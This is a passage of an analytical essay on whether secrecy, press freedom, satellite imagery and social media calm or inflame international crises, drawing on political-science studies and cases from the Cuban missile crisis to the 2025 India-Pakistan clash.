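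Secrecy had also helped to cause the crisis. Khrushchev shipped the missiles to Cuba covertly, and before the United States discovered them, Soviet officials privately assured the Kennedys that the weapons there were purely defensive. Fidel Castro had wanted to announce the deployment. Kennedy would have found it harder to object to missiles that a sovereign country had publicly agreed to accept, as Turkey had. The most dangerous secret lasted beyond the crisis. The Soviet force in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that it might have used against an American invasion. The officials planning that invasion did not know how many there were, or that their warheads had arrived.

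### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew, partly because their radio monitors heard Russian, but they did not announce it. Austin Carson, a political scientist who studies covert war, argues that rivals sometimes cooperate this way to keep a war limited. Each government can see what the other is doing, but as long as the two publics can't, neither leader has to answer demands for revenge, and each can take the other's silence as a sign that he also wants to avoid a wider war.

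This arrangement needs a good deal of openness between the governments. If Washington had not known who was flying the planes, Moscow would have learned nothing from the American silence. It also needs both sides to have something to lose from publicity. A government that wants a larger war, like Bismarck's in 1870, has good reason to go public.

Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* extends the argument from wars to international rules. It describes two ways in which exposing violations can weaken a rule, although scholars commonly assume that exposure strengthens it by shaming the violator and reassuring everyone else. In what the paper calls the pessimism mechanism, a state that discovers how many others are cheating may conclude that cheating is not very shameful. In the threat mechanism, a state may learn that a neighbour is building a weapon and decide that it needs one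 too.

In one model, a powerful state that enforces a rule discovers a violation and decides whether to reveal it. The enforcer should reveal the violation if exposure would make the violator stop. It hides the violation only if the violator would carry on regardless and exposure would lead other states to break the rule too.

They tested this on 13 nuclear weapons programmes, using declassified American documents. The United States concealed what it knew about the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In all five cases, American officials thought the programme was irreversible and feared that others would copy it. By 1969 Washington had concluded that Israel had a weapon. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told him that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", since Arab states might seek their own bomb or Soviet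 nuclear protection. That September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep quiet about it. A newspaper reported the programme the next year, but neither government confirmed the report.

These cases show what American officials believed would happen, but not whether they were right. They also support private disclosure less than they first appear to. Carnegie and Carson count a violation as publicized even if the United States told only other governments or an international organization about it. So in the five concealed cases, Washington was also withholding information from governments that a supporter of private disclosure would normally want to inform.

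Concealment also makes an enforcer's silence less reassuring. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its neighbour has a secret weapons programme. If the state knows that the enforcer detects 90 percent of such programmes and always reveals them, hearing nothing lowers its estimate to about 4 percent. If it knows that the enforcer hides what it finds, its estimate stays at 30 percent. Carnegie and Carson accept that frequent concealment can undermine confidence in a rule, and suggest that an international inspector with less freedom to keep quiet might do better.

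Argentina and Brazil are a better example of what private disclosure can achieve. Both had nuclear programmes that could have led to weapons, and each might have feared the other's. They began talks in 1967 and continued them intermittently until both gave up the programmes. According to Carnegie and Carson, the dialogue kept each side aware of the other's intentions and capabilities and prevented a nuclear rivalry. It helped that the two countries were not really enemies, and that American pressure annoyed them both enough to make them cooperate more closely.

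### Forums and monitors

The Concert of Europe gave governments a regular way to inform each other without informing the public. Before 1814, the European powers met two at a time to manage crises. Five states would need ten such meetings for each to see all the others once. Lindley argues in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics* that the Concert's main benefit was to bring everyone together to exchange views and check what they had heard. Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, expected to achieve more in a few days of meeting this way than in six months of writing letters.

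Lindley compared the first five crises of the Concert of Europe with the partition of Poland in 1772, which the powers had handled without a forum. He found that the Concert modestly increased what governments knew about one another in four of the five. This helped when a government saw a strong coalition against it and gave way, as Russia did over Saxony in 1815, or when opponents realized they were deadlocked and accepted it, but it seldom helped by calming fears. Governments also used the meetings to spread some false information during the Greek revolt against Turkish rule.

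Lindley's finding suggests that governments in the Concert more often discovered which of them was stronger than that they had misunderstood each other. People who recommend private diplomacy often expect it to clear up misunderstandings. Discovering who is stronger can end a crisis quickly when the weaker side has something it can accept losing. Otherwise, the same knowledge makes the weaker side easier to bully. Carnegie and Carson cite Lindley for the finding that information from monitors can backfire by helping governments coerce each other.

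United Nations monitors serve governments that do not trust each other's reports. After the 1973 war, Israel and Syria agreed to limit their forces near the ceasefire line on the Golan Heights and to let observers inspect those areas regularly. The front stayed largely quiet for decades. The observers probably helped, but Syria also had good military reasons not to attack. In Cyprus, as described earlier, honest reports did much less to reassure two sides that each expected the worst of the other.

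Publicity sometimes works better than private talks. If the public believes a dangerous rumour, the public has to hear the correction. In Cambodia, the peacekeepers' broadcasts calmed several election rumours, including one that the pencils in the polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal voters' choices to satellites. Telling the party leaders privately that this was untrue would not have helped. Lindley reports a turnout of 90 percent.

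### What secrecy hides

Leaders can use secrecy to prepare an attack as well as to compromise. In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs and were defeated within three days. Kennedy had approved the plan after secret discussions, as he would the blockade 18 months later. *The New York Times* had toned down a report on the preparations, and Kennedy afterwards told its managing editor that printing more would have saved him from a colossal mistake. Secret debate served him badly over the invasion but well over the blockade, so its value depends largely on whether the participants are willing to object.

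The secret bombing of Cambodia shows what can go wrong when rivals keep each other's secrets. Starting in 1969, American aircraft attacked North Vietnamese bases there for more than a year. North Vietnam knew about the raids but denied having troops in Cambodia, so it had little to gain by protesting. Its silence may have limited the diplomatic damage, but it also helped the Nixon administration keep the bombing from Americans and from nearly all of Congress, who might otherwise have stopped it. E-International Relations' *Secret Diplomacy and the “Dirty Hand” Problem* notes Kissinger's claim that secret talks, not the public ones, advanced the peace negotiations with Hanoi in the early 1970s. Even if he was right, the secrecy that protected those talks also protected the bombing.

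A secret agreement may also fail once the public learns of it. A Tufts University event report on mediation warns that people who feel blindsided by a deal may refuse to ratify it, and that negotiators who rely too much on secrecy invite leaks, true or false, intended to wreck the talks. Kennedy avoided this problem partly because he could remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey without a vote. His administration also lied about the deal when Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told Congress in early 1963 that there had been none. For years afterwards, Americans could conclude that firmness alone had made Khrushchev retreat, a dangerous belief for voters and future presidents.

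Voters are an uncertain check on this kind of conduct. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* reports three survey experiments, run in 2018 with about 3,000 American adults. Respondents read about an American operation in response to a foreign dictator or a civil war that threatened to spread. Some read that the government had told the public about the operation, and others read that it had kept the operation completely secret. They rated the government's actions on a seven-point scale, then rated them again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

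Before respondents knew the outcome, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points in the first two experiments. In the third, where military experts had said secrecy would not affect the result, it lowered approval by 0.9. Once respondents knew the outcome, these penalties shrank to between 0.2 and 0.5 points. Success raised approval by about 1.2 points, so a secret operation that succeeded was more popular than an open one that failed. The penalty for secrecy was not significantly larger when respondents had read that over 80 percent of the public opposed intervening.

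Myrick concludes that Americans prefer transparency only weakly and care much more about results. This makes secret bargaining look politically safer, because voters who later learn of a successful deal may well forgive it. But her experiments concerned covert operations in which no Americans died, and voters might judge a secret concession to an enemy more harshly than secret help for rebels.

The results also complicate Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo's argument, which Myrick discusses, that covert action can show a rival that a government is serious because exposure would be politically damaging at home. If voters forgive secrecy when an operation succeeds, the government has less to fear from exposure, and its covert action is less convincing. Forgiveness also does little to discourage reckless plans, because a president who is confident of success, even wrongly, as Kennedy was in April 1961,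 can expect voters to overlook the secrecy. Public debate beforehand might correct misplaced confidence, whereas punishment at the next election comes after the operation has failed.

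## Whether countries with free media have fewer and milder disputes

Openness seems to have prevented some wars and helped to start others. To find out which it does more often, political scientists have compared thousands of pairs of countries over many decades. They have found that pairs of countries with free media have fewer disputes. This seems to conflict with another of their findings, that the disputes newspapers cover most are the most likely to escalate.

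### Pairs of countries

In most of these studies, researchers look at each pair of countries in each year and record whether the two began a militarized dispute. They then estimate how the chance of a dispute varies with media freedom, allowing for other influences such as distance and military strength.

Van Belle (1997), in *Press Freedom and the Democratic Peace*, proposed a reason why two countries with free media might avoid fighting each other. A leader who wants public support for a confrontation needs to dominate the news about it. This is fairly easy when the other country's press is controlled, because journalists at home dismiss its reports as propaganda. If that press is free, they take its reports seriously and repeat them, so voters also hear the other country's case. Hutchison, Schiano and Whitten-Woodring (2016), in *When the Fourth Estate Becomes a Fifth Column*, cite Van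 Belle's later work among the evidence that such pairs fight less.

Choi and James (2007), in *Media Openness, Democracy and Militarized Interstate Disputes*, studied pairs of states from 1950 to 1992. They found that media openness had a "strong dampening effect" on disputes, including fatal ones. The effect remained statistically significant when they controlled for democracy, economic interdependence and shared membership of international organizations, the three things that modern followers of Kant usually credit with keeping the peace.

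*Reassessing the Democratic Peace* (Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell, 2018) uses a much larger dataset, with 541,560 yearly observations of pairs of countries, drawn from 173 countries between 1900 and 2010. It counts only disputes that killed at least one person. Its media freedom index combines experts' ratings of censorship, self-censorship, harassment of journalists, bias against the opposition, criticism of the government and the range of political views in the main outlets. The paper also uses four other indices of what might restrain a leader, which cover elections, legislatures, courts and civil society (unions, campaign groups and other organizations outside the government).

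When Hegre and colleagues tested each index separately, all five produced a similar pattern. Fatal disputes were much less likely when both countries scored highly, but a high score in only one of them did not bring the same benefit. Leaving out the control variables, their model has the form

log odds of a fatal dispute = *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*y* + *b*₃*xy*

where *x* and *y* are the two countries' scores, from 0 to 1. The estimates of *b*₁ and *b*₂ tended to be positive, and *b*₃ was negative. To take invented numbers, let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be 1 and *b*₃ be −3. Compared with a pair in which both countries score 0, the odds of a fatal dispute are about 2.7 times as high if one country scores 1, and about 63 percent lower if both do. On this evidence, a free press in South Korea does little to prevent a clash with North Korea.

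The finding about mixed pairs is not settled. Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez (2021) found that even pairs with different kinds of government are more peaceful if their average level of democracy is high. No two countries that both scored above 0.61 out of 1 on their measure of electoral democracy had ever gone to war with each other.

Nord, Lundstedt and Lindberg (2024) review the study by Hegre and colleagues, among others, in *Media Freedom, Democracy, and Security*. The media freedom representative of the OSCE, a European security organization, commissioned the report from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute in Gothenburg, which also compiles the ratings that Hegre and colleagues used. Nord and colleagues reran the Hegre study with a focus on media freedom. They found that a fatal dispute was much less likely when both countries had freer media than when either had a low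 score. They describe the effect as about as large as that of legislative and judicial checks on a leader.

Nord and colleagues conclude that the evidence is strong and that media freedom promotes international peace. Earlier in the same report, however, they acknowledge that fewer studies have directly examined media freedom than democracy, so the findings on media freedom are less robust. The more cautious statement is easier to defend. The OSCE representative's job is to promote media freedom, which is a reason to give more weight to the estimates than to the promotional statements, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong.

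### Disputes in the headlines

In *Media coverage and the escalation of militarized interstate disputes, 1992-2001*, the political scientists Ross Miller and Scott Bokemper instead examine whether disputes with more coverage are more likely to escalate once they have begun. They analysed more than 300 pairs of states in dispute and measured coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Times* of London.

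They found that a state facing a threat was more likely to escalate if the dispute received more coverage. Washburn (2016), in *Are 'wars of words' related to real wars?*, an account published by Miller's university, reports that front-page coverage in either newspaper raised the likelihood further. In roughly half of all militarized disputes, the target does not respond militarily, so a target's decision to use force is a meaningful step.

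Miller attributes the result to audience costs. In the signalling model, a public threat should make the target more likely to give way, but in Miller's study the targets of well-publicized threats fought more often. This fits the experiments on provocation and Kurizaki's argument that a public threat also makes it harder for the target to concede.

Another explanation is that editors give more space to disputes that already look dangerous. Suppose coverage has no effect on escalation, and three in ten disputes involve a troop build-up that reporters can see. Editors put 80 percent of those disputes on the front page and 20 percent of the others. Sixty percent of the disputes with a build-up escalate, as do 10 percent of the rest. Front-page disputes will then escalate 42 percent of the time, and the others 15 percent.

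Miller and Bokemper knew about this problem, which Miller calls "reciprocal causation". According to Washburn, they used a statistical model to separate the effect of coverage from the effects of things that attract it, including deaths, trade, the countries' power and American involvement. Miller says the correlation between coverage and escalation was still very strong. This makes it less likely that the correlation exists simply because bloodier disputes get more coverage. But a defence correspondent may cover a dispute because an official has said an attack is coming, and no dataset records that conversation. A more convincing test would compare disputes that stayed on the front page with similar ones that an earthquake or an election happened to push off it.

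Miller also warned that the model might not work as well after a decade of American wars against terrorism. He pointed to President Obama, who issued a threat over the use of chemical weapons in Syria and did not carry it out. Miller thought the model implied that Obama should have lost more public support than he did.

### How both results can hold

The comparisons of pairs mostly measure how often disputes begin, while Miller and Bokemper study what happens after they begin. As in the earlier comparison of open and closed states, open countries can fight less often even if their disputes escalate more readily. The table illustrates this for single pairs, using invented numbers.

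| | Disputes per 100 years | Share that escalate | Serious clashes per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of open countries | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Pair of closed countries | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |

The open countries have half as many serious clashes. They would lose this advantage only if their disputes escalated at least four times as often as those between closed countries.

Settling mild quarrels early would explain only part of this difference. Suppose both pairs start with the same four quarrels. If openness only settled the three mildest before they became disputes, the open pair would still have 0.4 serious clashes, and 40 percent of its disputes would escalate. In the table only 20 percent do, so openness must also have prevented half of the serious clashes, either by settling those quarrels early or by calming them later.

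The studies of fatal disputes avoid much of this difficulty. A fatal dispute has to begin and then become violent, so the yearly rate of fatal disputes combines the two stages, like the last column of the table. If the estimates are right, pairs of countries with free media have fewer fatal disputes overall, however often their disputes escalate. This combined rate is a better answer to the practical question than the rate of onset or escalation alone. But it doesn't show whether free media would reduce the number of large wars, because a border skirmish with one death counts the same as an invasion.

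Miller and Bokemper's result also does not show that open countries escalate more, since *The New York Times* can put a clash between two dictatorships on its front page. The result is most useful to a government already in a dispute, which might do well to keep that dispute out of the headlines. A government deciding whether to censor its press over the long term needs to consider all the disputes it could have, including those that a free press might prevent.

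### Press freedom or democracy

Countries with free media nearly always have other features that could keep them at peace. Nord and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.9 between democracy and their broader index of free expression and media freedom. Part of this correlation arises because V-Dem's democracy index itself includes freedom of expression, but elections, courts and newspapers also tend to improve or decline together.

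A correlation of 0.9 means the two measures share about 81 percent of their variation. In a simple linear model that includes both, the margin of error around the effect of media freedom would be about 2.3 times as wide as if they were unrelated. A researcher would need more than five times as much data to reach the same precision.

The cases that could separate the effect of free media from that of democracy are also unusual. Some autocracies have fairly free media, with scores of up to 0.8 on the free expression index, but no democracy scores below 0.64. Researchers can compare open autocracies with closed ones, but they cannot observe a democracy with a thoroughly censored press, so any estimate of how censorship would affect a democracy's foreign relations is an extrapolation.

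Hegre and colleagues tried to separate the influences by putting all five indices into one model. They had left freedom of expression out of their electoral index, which removed the built-in overlap, but the indices still correlated at 0.77 or more with one another in 2010. The table gives their measure of how well each index alone accounts for the record of fatal disputes, and what happened to its effect when they included the other four.

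| Index | Fit when tested separately (lower is better) | Effect when tested with the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 5,854.5 | Remains the strongest |
| Media freedom | 5,876.4 | Loses most of its explanatory power |
| Courts | 5,882.2 | Keeps a separate contribution |
| Legislature | 5,917.9 | Keeps a separate contribution |
| Elections | 5,945.7 | Indistinguishable from zero |

On its own, media freedom predicts peace between two countries well, second only to civil society. But it adds little once the model accounts for the strength of a country's civil society, courts and legislature. The published version, *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace* (2020), also identifies civil society as the strongest and most consistent predictor. According to Nord and colleagues, it tests media freedom only in an appendix, where the effect is significant and substantial.

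The five-index result seems to contradict Choi and James, whose finding on media openness held after they controlled for democracy. The results may differ because Choi and James used the Polity index as their control. Polity rates matters such as how a country chooses its chief executive and what limits the executive's power, but Hegre and colleagues point out that it has no direct measure of civil liberties. Choi and James's model could therefore have attributed the effect of an active civil society to media openness. Differences in the studies' periods and measures might also explain the gap.

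This result could mean either that the press is unimportant or that it works through other groups. Campaigners against a war need newspapers to reach the public, and legislators often learn from reporters what the executive has been doing. If free media keep the peace mainly by helping these groups, a model that compares countries with equally strong civil societies and legislatures will miss most of that benefit. Hegre and colleagues warn that their estimates cover only direct effects.

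*Peace and the Press*, a report in Reason magazine, describes a study by the economist Sudeshna Pal that raises a similar doubt. Across 98 countries, Pal found that greater press freedom went with improvement on all seven of her measures of instability, which included external conflict as well as ethnic tension, crime and disorder, and military participation in government. A free press might plausibly help with each of these, but a factor that seems to improve everything is often a proxy for good government in general.

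### Territory

Open countries may also have less to fight about. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) argue in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace* that democracies seldom face disputes over territory, which are far more likely than others to end in war. In one count they cite, 53 of 97 wars were over territory. People care intensely about land they live on or regard as part of their nation, so a government whose territory is threatened has to respond even if it believes the threat.

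Gibler and Hutchison cite figures from Mitchell and Prins on disputes between democracies from 1946 to 1992. Only two of the 23 disputes between countries with the highest possible democracy scores concerned territory, compared with 31 of the other 74. Disputes between established democracies are more often about fishing rights and sea boundaries, which seldom provoke street protests.

An example shows how much this could mislead a researcher. Suppose a pair of countries with settled borders has one dispute per century and a pair with unsettled borders has six, whether or not their media are free. If 80 percent of open pairs have settled borders but only 20 percent of closed pairs do, the open pairs will average two disputes per century and the closed pairs five. Free media would appear to prevent 60 percent of disputes even though they prevented none. The open pairs' disputes would probably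 also be milder, since a smaller share of them would be about land.

Gibler and Hutchison apply this argument to a later version of Schultz's test, in which the targets of democratic threats were less likely to respond with force. The dispute dataset includes clashes between armed forces, in which the target has by definition responded. Of 451 such cases, 353 list a non-democracy as an initiator, so including them makes targets seem more likely to resist non-democracies. The dataset also includes occupations that the target could not have answered in time. In 1854, for example, Venezuela occupied a Dutch island for months before the Netherlands found out. When Gibler and Hutchison accounted for the kind of issue and action involved, democracies did no better than other states in disputes over territory, and often did worse. This weakens the evidence that democratic threats are especially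 believable, but democracies may still have an advantage in disputes where the leader can choose what to fight over.

The case for territory as the hidden cause is not conclusive either. Hegre and his co-authors report in *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace* that their result holds when they control for rival explanations, including territory. This supports the view that civil society has a real effect, and perhaps that the media it relies on does too.

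The dispute data contain another distortion that could affect comparisons of open and closed countries. Gibler and Little's *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001* finds that the dataset mixes military actions by one state against another with actions against private citizens, such as the seizure of a fishing boat, which count only if the citizens' government protests. A government is probably more likely to protest when its newspapers are interviewing the crew's families. If so, the data will include some extra minor disputes for open countries, which would make those countries look more quarrelsome than they are and their disputes look milder. Gibler and Little think that mixing the two kinds of case biases most analyses and, according to their subtitle, looking only at fatal disputes will not fix it.

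### When peace comes first

Peace may also make a free press possible. Gibler and Hutchison describe how peace might make democracy more likely. A country whose neighbours threaten its land builds a large army, and its citizens and opposition parties rally behind the leader. The leader gains power and can also use the army against opponents at home. Once the borders are settled, these pressures ease and democracy has a better chance. The argument extends to newspapers, because a leader can silence critics more easily when he can call them traitors.

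War can quickly reduce press freedom. Britain had a free press in July 1914 and was censoring war news within weeks. In a dataset with one press rating per year, a low British score for 1914 would be partly a result of the war. Researchers can use the previous year's rating instead, but this only partly solves the problem, because governments often tighten control over the press while a conflict is still building.

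It would help to study countries whose media became freer for reasons unrelated to their security. The collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe suddenly freed the media in many countries, but it also changed alliances, governments and in some cases borders at the same time. The association between free media and peace still holds, but these complications make it hard to say how much safer a particular country would become if it lifted censorship and changed nothing else.

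### Free media in intolerant societies

Within countries, the effect of free media seems to depend heavily on citizens' attitudes. Hutchison and colleagues studied civil conflict, defined as fighting within a country that kills at least 25 people in a year. They used 207 observations from 80 countries, based on surveys between 1981 and 2008. They measured intolerance with a question about whom respondents would not want as neighbours. Respondents who rejected both immigrants and people of another race scored 2, and those who rejected neither scored 0.

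Media freedom alone had no statistically significant effect on the chance of civil conflict in the following year. But in countries with free media, that chance rose from about 5 percent at the lowest level of intolerance to about 84 percent at the highest. In countries without free media, it fell from about 31 percent to 3 percent, although the estimated effect of intolerance in those countries was not statistically significant.

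Hutchison and colleagues suggest that newspapers and broadcasters competing for an intolerant audience have a commercial reason to tell it what it wants to hear. Where most people are tolerant, competition rewards a broader range of views. Snyder and Ballentine make a similar argument about newly opened media markets, but in Hutchison and colleagues' account the danger comes from the audience and could persist long after censorship ends.

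The 84 percent figure calls for some caution. The average country scored only 0.32 for intolerance and the highest scored 1.39, so few observations lie near the high end of the scale. Countries where researchers can conduct surveys also tend to be more stable. Hutchison and colleagues think this makes their test harder to pass, but it also makes predictions about the most divided countries less certain.

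Nord and colleagues find a different kind of threshold. In their analysis, the risk of civil conflict rises as a country moves from fully controlled media to moderately free ones, then falls once its score on their index of free expression passes 0.42. The risk is lowest above 0.83, in countries that usually also have fair elections and the rule of law. Neither study measures how two countries' publics regard each other, so neither can show that free media make war more likely between nations that despise one another. But both suggest that an average across all countries could hide some where opening the media is dangerous, at least for a time.

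## Whether satellite images, leaks and social media calm crises or inflame them

During most of the disputes in those comparisons, people learned about foreign confrontations mainly from newspapers and broadcasters, which got many of their facts from governments. Today a private company can photograph a missile base that no government has acknowledged, and a passer-by can post a video of an explosion before the army comments. Finel and Lord argued that openness hides reliable signals among unreliable ones. The newer sources might ease that problem, since outsiders can check some of them independently, or worsen it, since there is so much more to check.

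### What each source can show

| Source | What it can reveal | How soon | Who decides what comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellites | Buildings, vehicles and damage visible from above | Hours to days | Companies, sometimes at a government's request |
| Released intelligence | A rival's plans and orders | When it suits the government | The government |
| Leaks | Internal assessments and doubts | Unpredictable | Someone acting without permission |
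| Posts | Official statements, eyewitness films, rumours | Minutes | Anyone with an account |

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land every day. Lin-Greenberg's MIT lecture slides, *Information Disclosure*, give its delivery time as three hours. The pictures can't show what is happening underground or what anyone intends. The New Republic warns that they sometimes give a distorted understanding of events.

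Released intelligence can reveal intentions, but governments usually hide how they obtained it, so the public has to take their word for it. A genuine leaked document can still mislead, because the leaker chooses which of several assessments to reveal.

Posts by leaders are harder to classify because a careless remark and a formal warning can appear on the same account. MIT News' *In international relations, it's the message, not the medium* describes a 2021 survey in which 977 members of the American public read either posts or White House statements from an imagined confrontation with Iran. On a five-point scale, they rated the statements' credibility at 3.30 and the posts' at 3.22. Foreign policy experts from the United States, India and Singapore gave them 3.10 and 3.11. Capital letters and exclamation marks made no difference, and about 73 percent of respondents thought officials produced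 posts the same way as formal statements.

So a president can threaten a rival effectively in a post, but he can also do so by accident. The survey doesn't show how a foreign ministry would react, since the ministry's analysts may know which posts the president's advisers never saw.

### What private companies reveal

In June 2018, President Trump wrote that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, news organizations published commercial satellite pictures of 13 hidden North Korean missile bases. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) uses this example to show that governments are losing control of the "disclosure decision", the choice of whether, when and how to reveal sensitive information about foreigners.

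Two survey experiments on 2,067 Americans in January 2020 tested how satellite images affect public support. In one, respondents read a presidential announcement that a rival was speeding up its nuclear programme and preparing to test a missile that could reach the United States. Some then read that the CIA, Planet Labs or the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had released images that confirmed or contradicted the president. The other experiment examined images of activities the government had not acknowledged. The sample had too many veterans and too few Hispanic and better-off respondents to represent the country exactly.

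Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos found that commercial satellite images shifted opinion and could strengthen or weaken the effect of similar information from the government. Respondents rated the intelligence agencies as more capable than a commercial firm (3.77 versus 3.29 on a five-point scale). But they also rated the agencies as more politicized (3.16 versus 2.89 on a four-point scale), which may help explain why a private firm can compete with them.

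Satellite images support the optimists if they expose a false claim that could start a war, and the pessimists if they reveal a threat that governments were quietly managing. In 2021 researchers found more than 100 suspected missile silos in western China on commercial images, and the American military all but confirmed the discovery afterwards. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* suggests that Washington probably knew already and may have kept quiet partly to avoid public pressure for a confrontation. Neither this discovery nor that of the North Korean bases led to a war. Trump even met Kim Jong-un again after the pictures of the bases came out, so a shift in opinion doesn't necessarily force a leader to act.

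Security companies make similar choices about cyber operations. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* summarizes Maschmeyer and Smeets's 2024 study in the *Journal of Peace Research*. They collected commercial firms' reports on cyber operations, measured how much news coverage each operation received, and used regression to test which features of the operations were associated with more coverage.

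| Feature of the operation | Association with news coverage |
|---|---|
| Uses a previously unknown software flaw (a "zero-day") | Significantly more |
| Disrupts or destroys instead of spying | More, but not statistically significant |
| Targets the military or financial sector | Less |
| Attributed to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea | No significant association |

The cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics generated over 2,000 news stories. The Mask, a sophisticated spying campaign that had run since at least 2007, received little news coverage when Kaspersky Lab exposed it in 2014. The features in the table explain only a limited part of the variation in coverage.

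Maschmeyer and Smeets call the result a "double bias", because companies choose which operations to report and journalists then choose which of those reports to cover. Oppenheimer (2024) adds that some attacks are easier to observe than others, so publicly known cases are a poor sample of all attacks. People who follow cyber conflict in the news may therefore worry most about technical novelty. Governments know about many more attacks than the public does and can often ignore them without looking weak, much as Washington ignored the Soviet pilots in Korea. This research does not measure whether coverage makes retaliation more likely.

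### Two victories at Balakot

A false story can sometimes make a crisis easier to end. Suppose each country's public will accept a ceasefire only if it believes its side has done at least as much damage as it has suffered. Country A has done 10 units of damage to country B and suffered 6. If everyone knows this, only A's public will accept. If B's public wrongly believes that B has done 12, both will accept. No true account could satisfy both publics unless the damage were equal. The false belief saves face, as a secret concession does, but leaders can create it in public.

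India and Pakistan came close to this in 2019. On 14 February a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and the Pakistan-based militant group Jaish-e-Mohammad claimed the attack. On 26 February Indian aircraft bombed a site near the Pakistani town of Balakot. India's foreign secretary said the strike had killed a very large number of militants, while Pakistan said the bombs had hit an empty wooded hillside.

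Pakistani aircraft retaliated the next day and shot down an Indian fighter. Pakistan first announced that it held two Indian pilots, then corrected the number to one. India said it had shot down a Pakistani F-16, which Pakistan denied. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, and the danger of a wider war receded.

The best public evidence about Balakot came too late to influence any of this. Arab News' *Satellite images show madrasa buildings still standing at scene of Indian bombing* (2019), a Reuters report, describes a Planet Labs image from 4 March, six days after the raid, that showed at least six buildings still standing at the religious school India said it had hit. Military Periscope's *Imagery Shows Site Of Indian Strike Largely Intact* (2019) adds that the site had changed little since April 2018.

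The picture didn't settle the argument in India. According to The Quint's *Satellite Images vs Bunker Buster Ammo*, Indian media said the bombs had penetrated the roofs and caused damage inside. An Indian analyst thought the site had probably been hit and repaired. Both explanations were possible, but India never produced public evidence of the deaths it claimed. The claim about the F-16 also looks doubtful, because *Foreign Policy* reported in April that American officials had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing.

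The comforting belief in India that the raid had succeeded was thus probably false, while Pakistanis' belief that it had achieved nothing was closer to the truth. These beliefs let both governments claim success. If Indians had known at once that the raid had missed, their government might have faced demands for another in the middle of an election season. Pakistanis might have demanded more than a limited reply if they had believed India's claim of mass deaths.

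This argument for the value of a comforting falsehood is reasonable but far from conclusive. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons, and foreign governments were pressing them to stop. India's claimed success at Balakot did not prevent the air battle the next day. Pakistan's decision to return the pilot may have done more to calm Indians than their beliefs about the bombing.

### The missile strike on Al Asad

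On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful commanders, in Baghdad. Five days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq housing American troops, mostly at Al Asad. Iranian state television said the missiles had killed 80 Americans. Trump said that no Americans had been harmed, and he responded with sanctions rather than military force.

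Both statements were false. The missiles killed no Americans, but the Pentagon gradually acknowledged that about 110 had suffered traumatic brain injuries. Trump's statement may have been an honest mistake, because symptoms of concussion can take time to appear. Each statement was still convenient for the government that made it, since Iranians who believed their television could think their government had avenged Soleimani, and Americans who believed Trump had less reason to demand further strikes.

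Commercial satellite imagery was quick in this case but of little use. Planet Labs pictures from the day of the attack showed several damaged structures at Al Asad, but they could not show concussions. The Pentagon first admitted injuries more than a week after the attack, when the immediate pressure had passed.

Trump might not have retaliated even if the injury count had been accurate. He later played down the injuries by calling them headaches, and there was little public demand to bomb Iran when the numbers emerged. Dafoe and colleagues found that an American death in a confrontation made the public much more willing to use force, and nobody died at Al Asad. Iran had also warned the Iraqi government beforehand, and it sent word through Swiss diplomats that its retaliation was over. Its foreign minister posted that Iran had "concluded" its measures and did not seek war, so in this case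 an official post was clear and reassuring. The false reports probably helped prevent escalation, but so did these other factors.

A few hours after the missile strike, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian officials denied it for three days, but citizens' films exposed it. By the time Iran admitted the truth on 11 January, foreign governments had blamed an Iranian missile and journalists had verified a film of it hitting the aircraft. The admission led Iranians to protest against their own government, not the United States.

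### Four days in May 2025

After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April 2025, India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets. The two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May.

By then, false reports had spread on both sides. Full Fact's *India-Pakistan misinformation circulates online following air strikes* found that a picture said to show one of the downed jets came from an Indian crash the previous September. DW traced a video of an alleged strike in Pakistan to an earlier post about Gaza. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) describes false stories that separatists had captured the Pakistani city of Quetta and that Pakistani drones had struck an Indian military post. An Indian outlet with 459,300 followers on X advised readers to spread any news that hurt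 Pakistan, "true or false".

Television made the confusion worse. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) describes coordinated campaigns in both countries and reports that major Indian channels broadcast unverified claims as breaking news. The think tank examined 437 misleading posts on X and found that 179 (41 percent) came from verified accounts, according to The Economic Times' *Operation Social Media*, an article that otherwise favours India's version of events. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) found false claims with millions of views that the platform had not moderated. Blue check marks and television logos were of little use in identifying reliable information, though they might once have helped.

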